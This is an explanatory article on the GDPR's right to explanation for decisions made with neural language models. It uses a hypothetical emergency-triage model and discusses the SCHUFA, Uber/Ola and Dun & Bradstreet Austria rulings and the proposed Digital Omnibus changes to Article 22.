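# The EU right to explanation and neural language models in high-stakes decisions

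## The legal provisions and how a language model reaches a decision

In European Union law, the right to explanation entitles people affected by an automated decision to learn how it was made. Its main source is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. A newer law, the AI Act, adds a second version of the right for some systems. The GDPR's examples of automated decisions are online credit applications and electronic recruiting. Organisations have since begun to use neural language models for decisions of similar importance. These programs learn how to process text from very large numbers of examples, and even their developers cannot directly see why a given text led to a given output. It is therefore unclear whether a hospital or bank that uses such a model can give the explanation the law requires.

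Automated systems have already harmed people. The biomedical ethicist Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, lists cases involving welfare fraud detection in Amsterdam and the UK, families in Japan wrongly flagged for child abuse investigations, and low-income residents of Telangana, India, who lost food subsidies. When a human official decides on welfare or medical care, people are used to set procedures and a route of appeal. Someone who receives only a program's output can't tell whether it rested on a wrong fact, an irrelevant one or a fair assessment, and so doesn't know what to dispute. Douglas concludes that the right to explanation is feasible only where the model is simple enough for people to follow its steps. If that is correct, the right isn't feasible for any current language model.

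### The text of the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A hospital that buys a model and runs it on its patients' notes is the controller for that use, and the company that developed the model usually is not. The duty to explain therefore often falls on an organisation that knows little about how the model works internally.

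Three provisions require the controller to disclose the same information, in the same words. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when the data come from another source, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks for access to their data. The controller must disclose that it uses automated decision-making covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved". It must also disclose "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for that person.

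Article 13 requires the controller to provide the information when it collects the data, and Article 14 requires it within a month at the latest. Often no decision has been made by then, so the controller can only describe how its system works in general. A person can make a request under Article 15 after the decision, when they want to know about their own case. Custers and Heijne (2022) call this right of access essential for exercising the other rights under the GDPR.

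Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access, in clear and plain language. A file with all of a model's internal numbers would not meet this requirement.

Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, grants in its first paragraph "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" the person. The second paragraph makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, where EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or where the person has given explicit consent. For the contract and consent exceptions, the third paragraph requires the controller to provide its own safeguards, including at least the right to "human intervention on the part of the controller"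 and the right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision".

The fourth paragraph is stricter about sensitive data, which include health data. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. An emergency-desk note is health data, so a hospital that lets a model alone decide who waits would have to meet these stricter conditions.

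None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. Only Recital 71 does, in its list of safeguards that should accompany automated decisions. Like Article 22(3), the list includes human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to challenge the outcome, but it also includes an explanation of the decision reached. Recitals open an EU regulation and give the reasons for it, but only the articles that follow set binding rules. Courts use recitals to choose between possible readings of an article, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out.

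Legal scholars argued for years about this omission from Article 22(3). Some concluded from it that people have a limited right to be informed about the system, but no right to an explanation of their own case. Others answered that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" already amounts to a right to explanation, because people need such information to use their other rights. The second argument looks stronger for requests made after a decision, since it's hard to see how anyone could contest an outcome without knowing its grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a position much closer to this second view in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment.

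That judgment was a preliminary ruling, which is how most questions about the GDPR's meaning reach the Court. A national court pauses a case and asks the Court of Justice what a piece of EU law means. The Court answers only that question, and the national court applies the answer to the facts. The procedure exists to secure uniform interpretation across the Union, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016). The ruling binds the court that asked, as the law firm MHC notes in its glossary *Preliminary references*, and in practice courts in other member states follow the same reading. So a ruling on a credit score in Austria can shape what a hospital in Portugal owes its patients, though it won't settle whether that hospital has met the standard.

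The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which the law permits automated decisions. It would also let a controller use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The EU's data protection authorities replied that the prohibition in principle should stay. An early draft from the member states seems to have dropped the redesign. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists it among the changes that had been removed.

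The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026) gives February as the expected date in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The 2016 wording remains the law until the institutions agree on something else.

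### From a note to a decision

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a language model on the notes that staff type at its emergency desk. For each note, the model outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the label "urgent". The hospital has set a threshold of 0.5, and patients whose notes score at or above it see a doctor straight away, while the rest wait. One patient's note contains the phrases "chest pain" and "history of anxiety". It scores 0.35, so the patient waits. The table shows what the same note would score with one or both phrases removed. All four scores are made up.

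| Phrases in the note | Score for "urgent" | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "chest pain" and "history of anxiety" | 0.35 | Patient waits |
| "chest pain" only | 0.80 | Patient sees a doctor at once |
| "history of anxiety" only | 0.05 | Patient waits |
| Neither | 0.10 | Patient waits |

The software first splits the note into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Pain" might be a single token, while a rare drug name might be split into four or five. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that initially represents the token.

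These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts every vector in light of the others. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the main tool for this is self-attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. It then compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, and each comparison produces a number. A function called softmax turns those numbers into weights that add up to 1, and the token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole note at once:

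$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d_q is the number of entries in each query vector. Dividing by the square root of d_q keeps the comparisons from growing too large. After one step, the vector for "pain" includes information from "chest" and "anxiety". A model repeats this step over a dozen layers or many more, with other calculations in between.

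At the end, the triage model condenses the note into one final vector h. It multiplies h by one more set of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

For the patient's note, s is about −0.62, which gives a p of 0.35. If the note contained only "chest pain", s would be about 1.39 and p would be 0.80. Someone has to check the scores against what happened to real patients, and find that they match, before a p of 0.35 can be taken to mean that 35 in 100 such patients are urgent cases, even though people tend to call p a probability.

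The model produces only the score, and the hospital chooses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the same patient would have gone straight through. This part of the logic is easy to explain because people chose the threshold and can give their reasons, such as the number of doctors on shift or how many missed emergencies they were prepared to risk.

An automatic procedure sets the model's learned numbers, which developers call parameters. During training, the model processes past notes, each with the label treated as correct, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error a little each time. No line of the program contains a rule about anxiety. Many past patients with both phrases in their notes may have turned out to have had panic attacks. Or perhaps staff used to take such patients less seriously, and the model learned that pattern from their labels. A patient contesting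 the decision would want to know which explanation is true, but a score of 0.35 is consistent with both.

### Classifiers and generative models

The triage model is a classifier, which takes in text and outputs a score for one or more fixed labels. Many classifiers descend from BERT, a Google model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that these models did well at tasks such as text classification but lagged at open-ended conversation. Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

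A hospital could build its triage tool from a generative model too. It would put the note into a prompt, ask whether the case is urgent, and then either compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token or use the written answer. The first method still gives a score. The second may give no score or threshold, and if the software picks tokens partly at random, the same note can get a different answer on a second run. A generative model can also write out reasons for its answer. Reasons are faithful if they correctly describe what led to the output, and reasons that read well may not be faithful.

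### Why text is harder to explain than a form

Douglas contrasts language models with a decision tree that assesses loan applications through a short series of questions about income, employment history, credit history and loan size. Anyone can trace an applicant's path through the tree and see at which question the application failed. Each field on the application form has a name and means the same thing for every applicant.

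A triage note is free text. Staff might write "history of anxiety", "known panic disorder" or "anxious, hx of same", and the model has to handle all of them, including any typing errors. It isn't obvious which units of text an explanation should refer to. The model works with single tokens, but telling a patient that the word "of" counted slightly against them would be absurd. Phrases make more sense to people, but someone has to decide where each one starts and ends. Omissions are also hard to interpret. If a note doesn't mention anxiety, the patient may have no such history or nobody may have asked, whereas a form can record "no" in the box for anxiety.

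A word's effect on the score also depends on its context. "Pain" suggests opposite conclusions in "severe chest pain" and "denies chest pain", and self-attention is designed to pick up such differences. In the invented scores, adding "history of anxiety" to a note without "chest pain" lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.05. Adding it to a note with "chest pain" lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.35, a drop nine times as large. So even someone who knows all four scores can't give a single figure for how much the anxiety counted. In a simple points system for credit, by contrast, a missed payment can take the same number of points off every applicant's score.

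The size of the models makes their decisions harder to explain. Large language models typically have billions of parameters, and a single output can depend on a huge share of them. The same parameters also help to process texts about football or tax law. The hospital's technicians, if they have the model's files, could in principle print every multiplication that led to 0.35, but the printout would be far too long to read and would have no entry labelled "anxiety". Atakishiyev and colleagues describe these models as black boxes in this sense, and add that it remains unclear what gives the recent ones their abilities. The patient's request under Article 15 therefore requires someone to turn the arithmetic into a few sentences that are intelligible and true.

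## When a decision counts as solely automated

The patient whose note scored 0.35 has a definite right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" only if Article 22 covers the hospital's decision. For other decisions, the words "at least in those cases" make it arguable whether the right applies. Most organisations that use language models keep a person somewhere in the process, so they have a reason to say that Article 22 doesn't apply to them. Since 2023, courts and regulators have looked more closely at what that person does.

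### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR defines none of these three conditions. The most detailed guidance is in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party brought together the national data protection authorities until 2018, when the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it and endorsed the guidelines. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how the authorities that issue fines interpret the law.

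Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles "without any actual influence on the result". An employee who clicks "confirm" on every output therefore does not take a system outside Article 22, although a literal reading of "solely" would suggest otherwise. Human oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", which requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

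At the emergency desk, a receptionist without medical training would lack the competence to change the triage level, even if the software let them. A nurse who saw the score but not the note wouldn't be considering all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, the controller should also record what part humans play, and at what stage. This record belongs in its data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

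Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. The Working Party's examples include cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit and refusing someone entry to a country. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The Working Party thinks that decisions such as those about access to health services, credit, jobs and university places could qualify.

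Triage affects access to health services, though not always by much. An extra twenty-minute wait probably isn't significant for a patient with a sprained ankle, but it could be fatal for one having a heart attack. When the model produces its score, nobody knows which kind of patient is waiting. Since the guidelines refer to a decision's potential to significantly affect someone, Article 22 could still cover a patient who waited and came to no harm.

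Although the article is worded as a "right", the Working Party reads it as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. The Court of Justice later took the same view. The hospital's use of the system must therefore fall under one of the exceptions before the hospital switches it on.

Solely automated decisions are difficult to justify when they use health data. Article 22(4) of the GDPR allows them only with the patient's explicit consent or under a public-interest law. A contract with the patient isn't enough. Nor is the ground hospitals normally use to process patients' notes, which is that diagnosis and care require it, or the separate ground for protecting the life of someone who can't consent. Consent must be freely given, and someone with chest pain at an emergency desk is in a poor position to refuse. The hospital would at least have to offer a human assessment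 to patients who did refuse. A hospital that wants a model to triage everyone by itself probably needs a specific law to permit it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors it had used and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

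Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ sued, and the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that it can, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

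The Court considered each of the three conditions. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", so the concept is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. The score therefore plays a determining role and significantly affects the person, even though another company sends the refusal.

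The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ couldn't demand the logic behind her score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She might be able to demand it from the bank, but the bank generally doesn't have it, so nobody could fulfil her right. This seems the strongest part of the reasoning, and it is clearly relevant to organisations that buy a model's scores from another company. A hospital that runs a bought model on its own patients is in a different position, because it calculates the scores itself and is the controller.

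The judgment makes one of the Working Party's examples unreliable. The guidelines place a loan outside Article 22 if a human decides on it using an automatically produced profile. After SCHUFA, if the human relies strongly on the profile, its producer has already made a solely automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law supplied one, because the relevant statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

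The Court gave no figure for "strongly". Relying on the score in almost all cases is enough, but the Court didn't say whether the same is true if a lender follows it in 70% of cases or treats it as one factor among several. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single organisation. The Court was worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved, whereas a patient at least knows whom to ask if one hospital both calculates the score and makes the final decision.

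### Uber and Ola

Courts and regulators have examined human review mainly in cases involving ride-hailing companies. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor. In one of them, Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber argued that a specialist team had reviewed the drivers' cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers were qualified or had any real influence on the outcome, and the reviewers had not spoken with the drivers. It considered the human involvement little more than symbolic.

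In the other two rulings, which concerned requests for information, the court applied Article 22 to systems that ran continuously in the background, such as Uber's allocation of rides and Ola's fraud scores for drivers. A single ride matters little to a driver, but together the allocations determine the driver's income. Many uses of language models resemble these systems more than they resemble a loan refusal.

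The Dutch data protection authority went much further in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, took to the French authority, the CNIL. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

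The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed them if their ratings stayed low. Signs of fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) treats these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found a breach of Article 13, because Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB.

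Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine, but not to whether Article 22 applied. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%.

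The more important point for other controllers is that the authority treated even temporary suspensions as significant, because drivers earned nothing through Uber while they lasted. If that view survives, a hospital can't assume that a delay falls outside Article 22 just because it ends the same day. But for now this is only a regulator's position, since Uber has appealed and no court has given a final judgment. The fine also offers little guidance on how much human review is enough, because the authority found none. The Court of Appeal's ruling on closed accounts is more useful there, because Uber did have reviewers in that case and their review still wasn't enough.

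### Four uses of a language model

The clearest case is a model that sets a patient's triage level, which is a decision, with no human taking part. Managers chose the threshold of 0.5, but they never considered this particular patient, so the decision is still solely automated. The only real doubt is whether its effects are significant enough, and it would be risky for a hospital to rely on that doubt because the Working Party lists access to health services as an example of a significant effect. The hospital would need explicit consent or a suitable law, and the patient could ask for the logic involved under Article 15.

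It is much less clear whether a decision is solely automated when the model proposes a level and a nurse nearly always accepts it. Suppose nurses keep 963 of every 1,000 proposed levels. They might read each note, look at the patient and usually agree with a good model. Or they might have only ten seconds per patient and accept the level that is already filled in. Only the first group exercises meaningful oversight under the guidelines, so the acceptance rate alone does not show whether oversight is meaningful. A hospital that wants to rely on its nurses' oversight should have evidence of what they do, such as the time they spend, the information on their screens and their reasons when they disagree. Research on how far clinicians defer to AI advice is also relevant.

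The overall rate can also mislead because it combines changes in both directions. Suppose the model marks 700 of those 1,000 notes as "wait" and 300 as "urgent", and the nurses make 37 changes. If 30 of these move patients down from "urgent", then the nurses move up only 7 of the 700 patients told to wait, or 1%. The key finding in SCHUFA was how often a low score led to a refusal, not how often banks followed scores in general. By analogy, the relevant figure for the hospital is the 99% of "wait" levels that its nurses leave in place. That resembles the banks' "almost all cases", though the Court might still distinguish a nurse who examines the patient from a bank that mostly reads a number.

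A language model can also summarise a long file for a doctor who then decides. This will usually fall outside Article 22, because the doctor has authority and competence, and a neutral summary doesn't rank or grade the patient. But the doctor may read only the summary. If it mentions the history of anxiety and leaves out the chest pain, the decision is formally the doctor's but rests on the model's selection. Arguably such a doctor hasn't considered all the relevant data. A summary that ends with "probably a panic attack" is closer still to SCHUFA, because it contains an assessment on which the doctor might draw strongly. The Court has not ruled on a written summary, however, and SCHUFA concerned a score that lenders followed almost mechanically.

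Finally, the hospital might drop the threshold, have the model rank everyone in the waiting room by score, and call patients in that order. Each patient's place in the queue then comes from the model alone, unless a nurse reviews the order. The Dutch rulings on ride allocation suggest that this kind of sorting can count as a decision, even though every patient eventually sees a doctor. The effects are uncertain. Moving from fourth to fifth place may add a few minutes to a patient's wait, while someone near the bottom of a busy queue could wait for hours as new arrivals keep overtaking them. Their wait then depends partly on other patients' notes. The Working Party accepted that other people's behaviour can produce a significant effect, and gave the example of a card company that cuts a customer's limit because of the neighbours' shopping habits.

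Legal duties still apply to a decision outside Article 22. The patient can request their personal data, which according to the guidelines includes both the profile and the data used to create it. Some other EU laws, including the AI Act, also require explanations for certain decisions in which a human takes part.

### The proposed changes to Article 22 and access requests

The Digital Omnibus would open the contract exception to decisions that a human could also have taken. At present, a controller relying on the exception has to show that automation is necessary. Under the Working Party's strict reading, automation isn't necessary if another effective and less intrusive method exists. The Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. A lender with a few dozen applications a day would struggle to make that argument.

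The Commission's stated reasons are legal certainty and lower compliance costs. The first has some merit, because a person could in principle make almost any decision, so a very strict reading of "necessary" would leave the contract exception with almost nothing to cover. But if the fact that a human could make the decision no longer counts against automating it, it's hard to see what "necessary" would still exclude.

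In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the plan to turn the right into a list of conditions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes Article 22 as a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions and the proposal as an attempt to weaken it. Apart from the contract exception, the old and new wordings would permit much the same decisions. The change would probably matter in doubtful cases, where a court that starts from a person's right may read the exceptions more narrowly.

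Member states partly agreed with the critics, but the February draft that left Article 22 unchanged was not final. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second compromise from April, the new text "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The note explains that Recital 38 would still clarify for controllers that automation need not be the only way of taking a decision to count as necessary. The Council therefore restored the right but kept the Commission's more practical change, at least as interpretive guidance.

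Supporters of the reform were unhappy with this approach. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on a law and economics blog, complains that the Council was shortening the statute, lengthening the recitals and giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The dispute makes little difference to the hospital, though banks and employers have more to gain. The Council's May text keeps the separate rule for health data, and a broader contract exception doesn't remove the hospital's need for explicit consent or a public-interest law.

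The proposed changes to access requests could affect patients more. A controller can already refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for it. The Commission would extend this to people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would also treat overly broad requests as excessive and lower the burden of proof for controllers to show that a request is excessive. Suppose the patient's condition worsened during the wait and they want to know the system's logic so that they can sue. The hospital could argue that a lawsuit is not a data protection purpose. It could also object that the request is too broad, although a patient who has never seen the system can hardly be expected to ask a precise question about it.

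The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the third compromise text, from May, replaces the purpose test with a test of "abusive intention", which the controller has to demonstrate. Its examples include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. This is better for the patient, since wanting evidence for a genuine claim is not in itself abusive. Some risk remains because another example is a request made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a hospital facing a lawsuit might try to use.

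The file then stalled in the Council. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*, the text disappeared from the agenda of the member states' ambassadors and was left to the incoming Irish presidency. White's account of the position agreed in October mentions no further change to Article 22, so the May text is probably still a fair guide to what the member states want. In December 2026 the talks are still waiting for Parliament. For now, a bank that automates its loan decisions has to meet the existing necessity test, and a patient can request access to their data without giving a reason.

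## What the GDPR requires an explanation to contain

Suppose Article 22 covers the triage decision and the patient asks the hospital for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The hospital could send a standard leaflet explaining how the developers trained the model and what staff use its scores for. Or it could write that this patient's note scored 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5, and that the phrase "history of anxiety" lowered the score. Lawyers disagreed for almost a decade about which of these answers the GDPR requires, until the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled on the "meaningful information" requirement in February 2025.

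### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) supplied much of the vocabulary for the dispute. It distinguishes explanations of "system functionality" from explanations of "specific decisions". The first kind covers a system's general logic and purpose, such as the types of data it considers. The second covers the reasons and circumstances of one case, such as how much weight each piece of a person's data carried. Before a system makes a decision, only its functionality can be explained.

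| | Before the decision | After the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system | "Our model scores notes for urgency. Patients below 0.5 wait." | The same statement |
| This decision | Not yet possible | "Your note scored 0.35. Without 'history of anxiety' it would have scored 0.80." |

Wachter and colleagues allow an exception when a model is simple and the organisation discloses all of it, because people can then in principle work out the reasons for a decision in advance. A customer with the complete table for a points-based credit score could calculate their own score. A patient could not predict a score of 0.35 from a leaflet about a language model, so a right to an explanation of only the system is worth much less to that patient.

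### The dispute over whether the right exists

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, under which users could ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. As Wachter and colleagues quote it, the argument combined three articles. Article 22 requires safeguards when organisations profile people, and Articles 13 and 14 entitle those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Goodman and Flaxman took this to mean that someone has to explain the algorithm's decision.

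Wachter and colleagues rejected the argument at each step. Only the non-binding Recital 71 lists an explanation among the safeguards. It had appeared in an earlier draft, so the lawmakers seem to have left it out of the articles on purpose. The notices under Articles 13 and 14 come too early to explain a decision.

That left the right of access in Article 15. Wachter and colleagues looked at how countries and courts had applied the equivalent right in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. They concluded that it covered only the functioning of the system, and called the result a "right to be informed". They warned that the GDPR could turn out "toothless" and recommended changes to the law.

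Their reading of Article 22(3) is hard to fault on the text. The argument about Article 15 is weaker, because practice under an older law can't settle what a new one means, and the drafting history of one article is weak evidence of what another means.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles responded in 2017 by focusing on the word "meaningful". They argue that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. A patient who knows how the model works in general, but not which factors counted in their own case, has little basis for contesting the decision. Because this argument relies on a binding article, it doesn't require the recital to be binding.

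Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, also writing in 2017, doubted that the right would achieve much even if it existed. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to use an explanation, and some harms don't show up in a single case. Learning that "history of anxiety" lowered one score wouldn't tell the patient whether the model gives too little weight to chest pain in women. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply to the whole system, such as impact assessments and certification. This is a serious objection to relying on explanations alone, but it doesn't change what a controller owes someone who asks for one.

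### A refused phone contract

The case that reached the Court began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was protected as a trade secret.

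According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, the company gave CK a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had found her unable to pay even €10 a month. The explanation therefore lacked detail and also seemed to describe a different assessment from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

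In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had breached Article 15(1)(h). The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it thought the company had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide what the company must hand over.

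The Vienna court appointed an expert, who proposed that CK receive the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. CK would also need other people's results to check that the formula was the one actually used. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General who advised the CJEU, reports in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases from the same period, without anonymisation. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires all this.

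### How the Court interpreted the phrase

The CJEU started with the wording, which differs between the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word for "useful" information, the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that emphasize the information's importance. The English "meaningful" and the German "aussagekräftig" can mean either that the information is intelligible or that it is valuable. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy each of them.

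The Court also combined language versions to interpret "logic". The Czech text uses a word for "procedure" and the Polish text a word for "principles". "Meaningful information about the logic involved" therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which an automated system uses personal data to reach a specific result.

Article 12(1) supports this reading, because it requires everything a controller provides under Article 15 to be concise, transparent and intelligible. The Court also noted the Article 29 Working Party's advice to add "real, tangible examples" when describing the consequences of the processing.

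The Court relied most on the purpose of the right. It held that, for a solely automated decision, people have this right mainly so that they can express their view and contest the outcome under Article 22(3), and that they can't do either properly without first understanding the reasons. Selbst and Powles had argued something similar. The Court then cited Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

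The hospital's leaflet would therefore not be enough, since it leaves out the result. The main objection of Wachter and colleagues does not apply to the Court's reasoning, because the Court used the recital only to interpret a binding article.

Because the right belongs to Article 15, the patient has to ask for the explanation. The hospital needn't attach one to every triage decision, but it must tell patients beforehand that it makes automated decisions. This notice matters because few people will ask for the logic of a decision they believe a nurse made. A hospital that relies on a special law falls outside the list of safeguards in Article 22(3), but it would probably still owe the explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) refers to all the automated decisions that Article 22 covers.

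### What is enough and what is not

The Vienna court had in effect asked whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation. The CJEU left that word out of its answer and held that the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, using relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

A controller can't meet this test just by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. For the triage model, this rules out both the parameter file and a printout of every multiplication. Following the Working Party, the Court accepted that the controller should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria, and that it doesn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

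A controller also can't excuse itself by pointing to the complexity of its system. This is probably the judgment's most important point for users of language models. A hospital that honestly tells a patient "the model is a neural network and nobody can say why it gave this score" still hasn't met its duty. The Court did not consider what should happen if no explanation is both accurate and short enough to understand. The credit score in CK's case came from a formula that an expert could read, so the problem didn't arise.

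The person must at least be able to understand which of their data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but this addition fits the judgment's requirement to explain the principles as well as the data. In the hospital's case, "we used your triage note" would identify the data but not explain how the system used it.

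The Court suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be telling the patient that the note would have scored 0.80 without "history of anxiety". Such counterfactual explanations appeal to controllers because they are short and reveal little about the model. But the Court left the finding to the national court, and it was considering a credit profile with a limited set of factors. It did not approve the method for free text, which anyone can vary in countless ways.

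### Checking whether the explanation is true

CK had good reason to distrust what Dun & Bradstreet told her. The Vienna court therefore asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can check that it is accurate and that the decision was really based on it. The court feared that controllers could otherwise provide false information, which would make the right useless.

The Advocate General had largely agreed. According to a commentary on his opinion by AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, his test was that the explanation should let the person verify objectively that the method and criteria are consistent with the result and caused it. He thought anonymised examples of similar cases might help. AlgoSoc saw a conflict between this test and the demand for short, plain explanations, and expected it could push organisations towards simpler models for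 important decisions.

The CJEU split the problem into parts instead of adopting the test. CK can use the general right in the opening words of Article 15(1) to see her personal data and check that they are correct. If Dun & Bradstreet never gave her the profile it had sent to the operator, she can demand that too. The company must also explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the favourable score it had shown her.

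This would help CK a great deal, but it doesn't give people a general way to test an explanation against the system. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, so a hospital that invents a reason breaks the law, but the patient has no guaranteed way of finding out. They might notice a contradiction, as CK did when a good score was followed by a refusal. A plausible but wrong explanation contains no such clue. If the hospital attributes the wait to a low blood pressure reading when the word "anxiety" mainly drove the model's output, the letter will look normal to the patient.

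The patient would then depend on a data protection authority or a court. Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need from a controller. With a credit formula, an expert could check the score by recalculating it. Recalculating the triage model's 0.35 would confirm only the score, and the expert would still have to establish whether the stated reason was the real one.

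### Trade secrets

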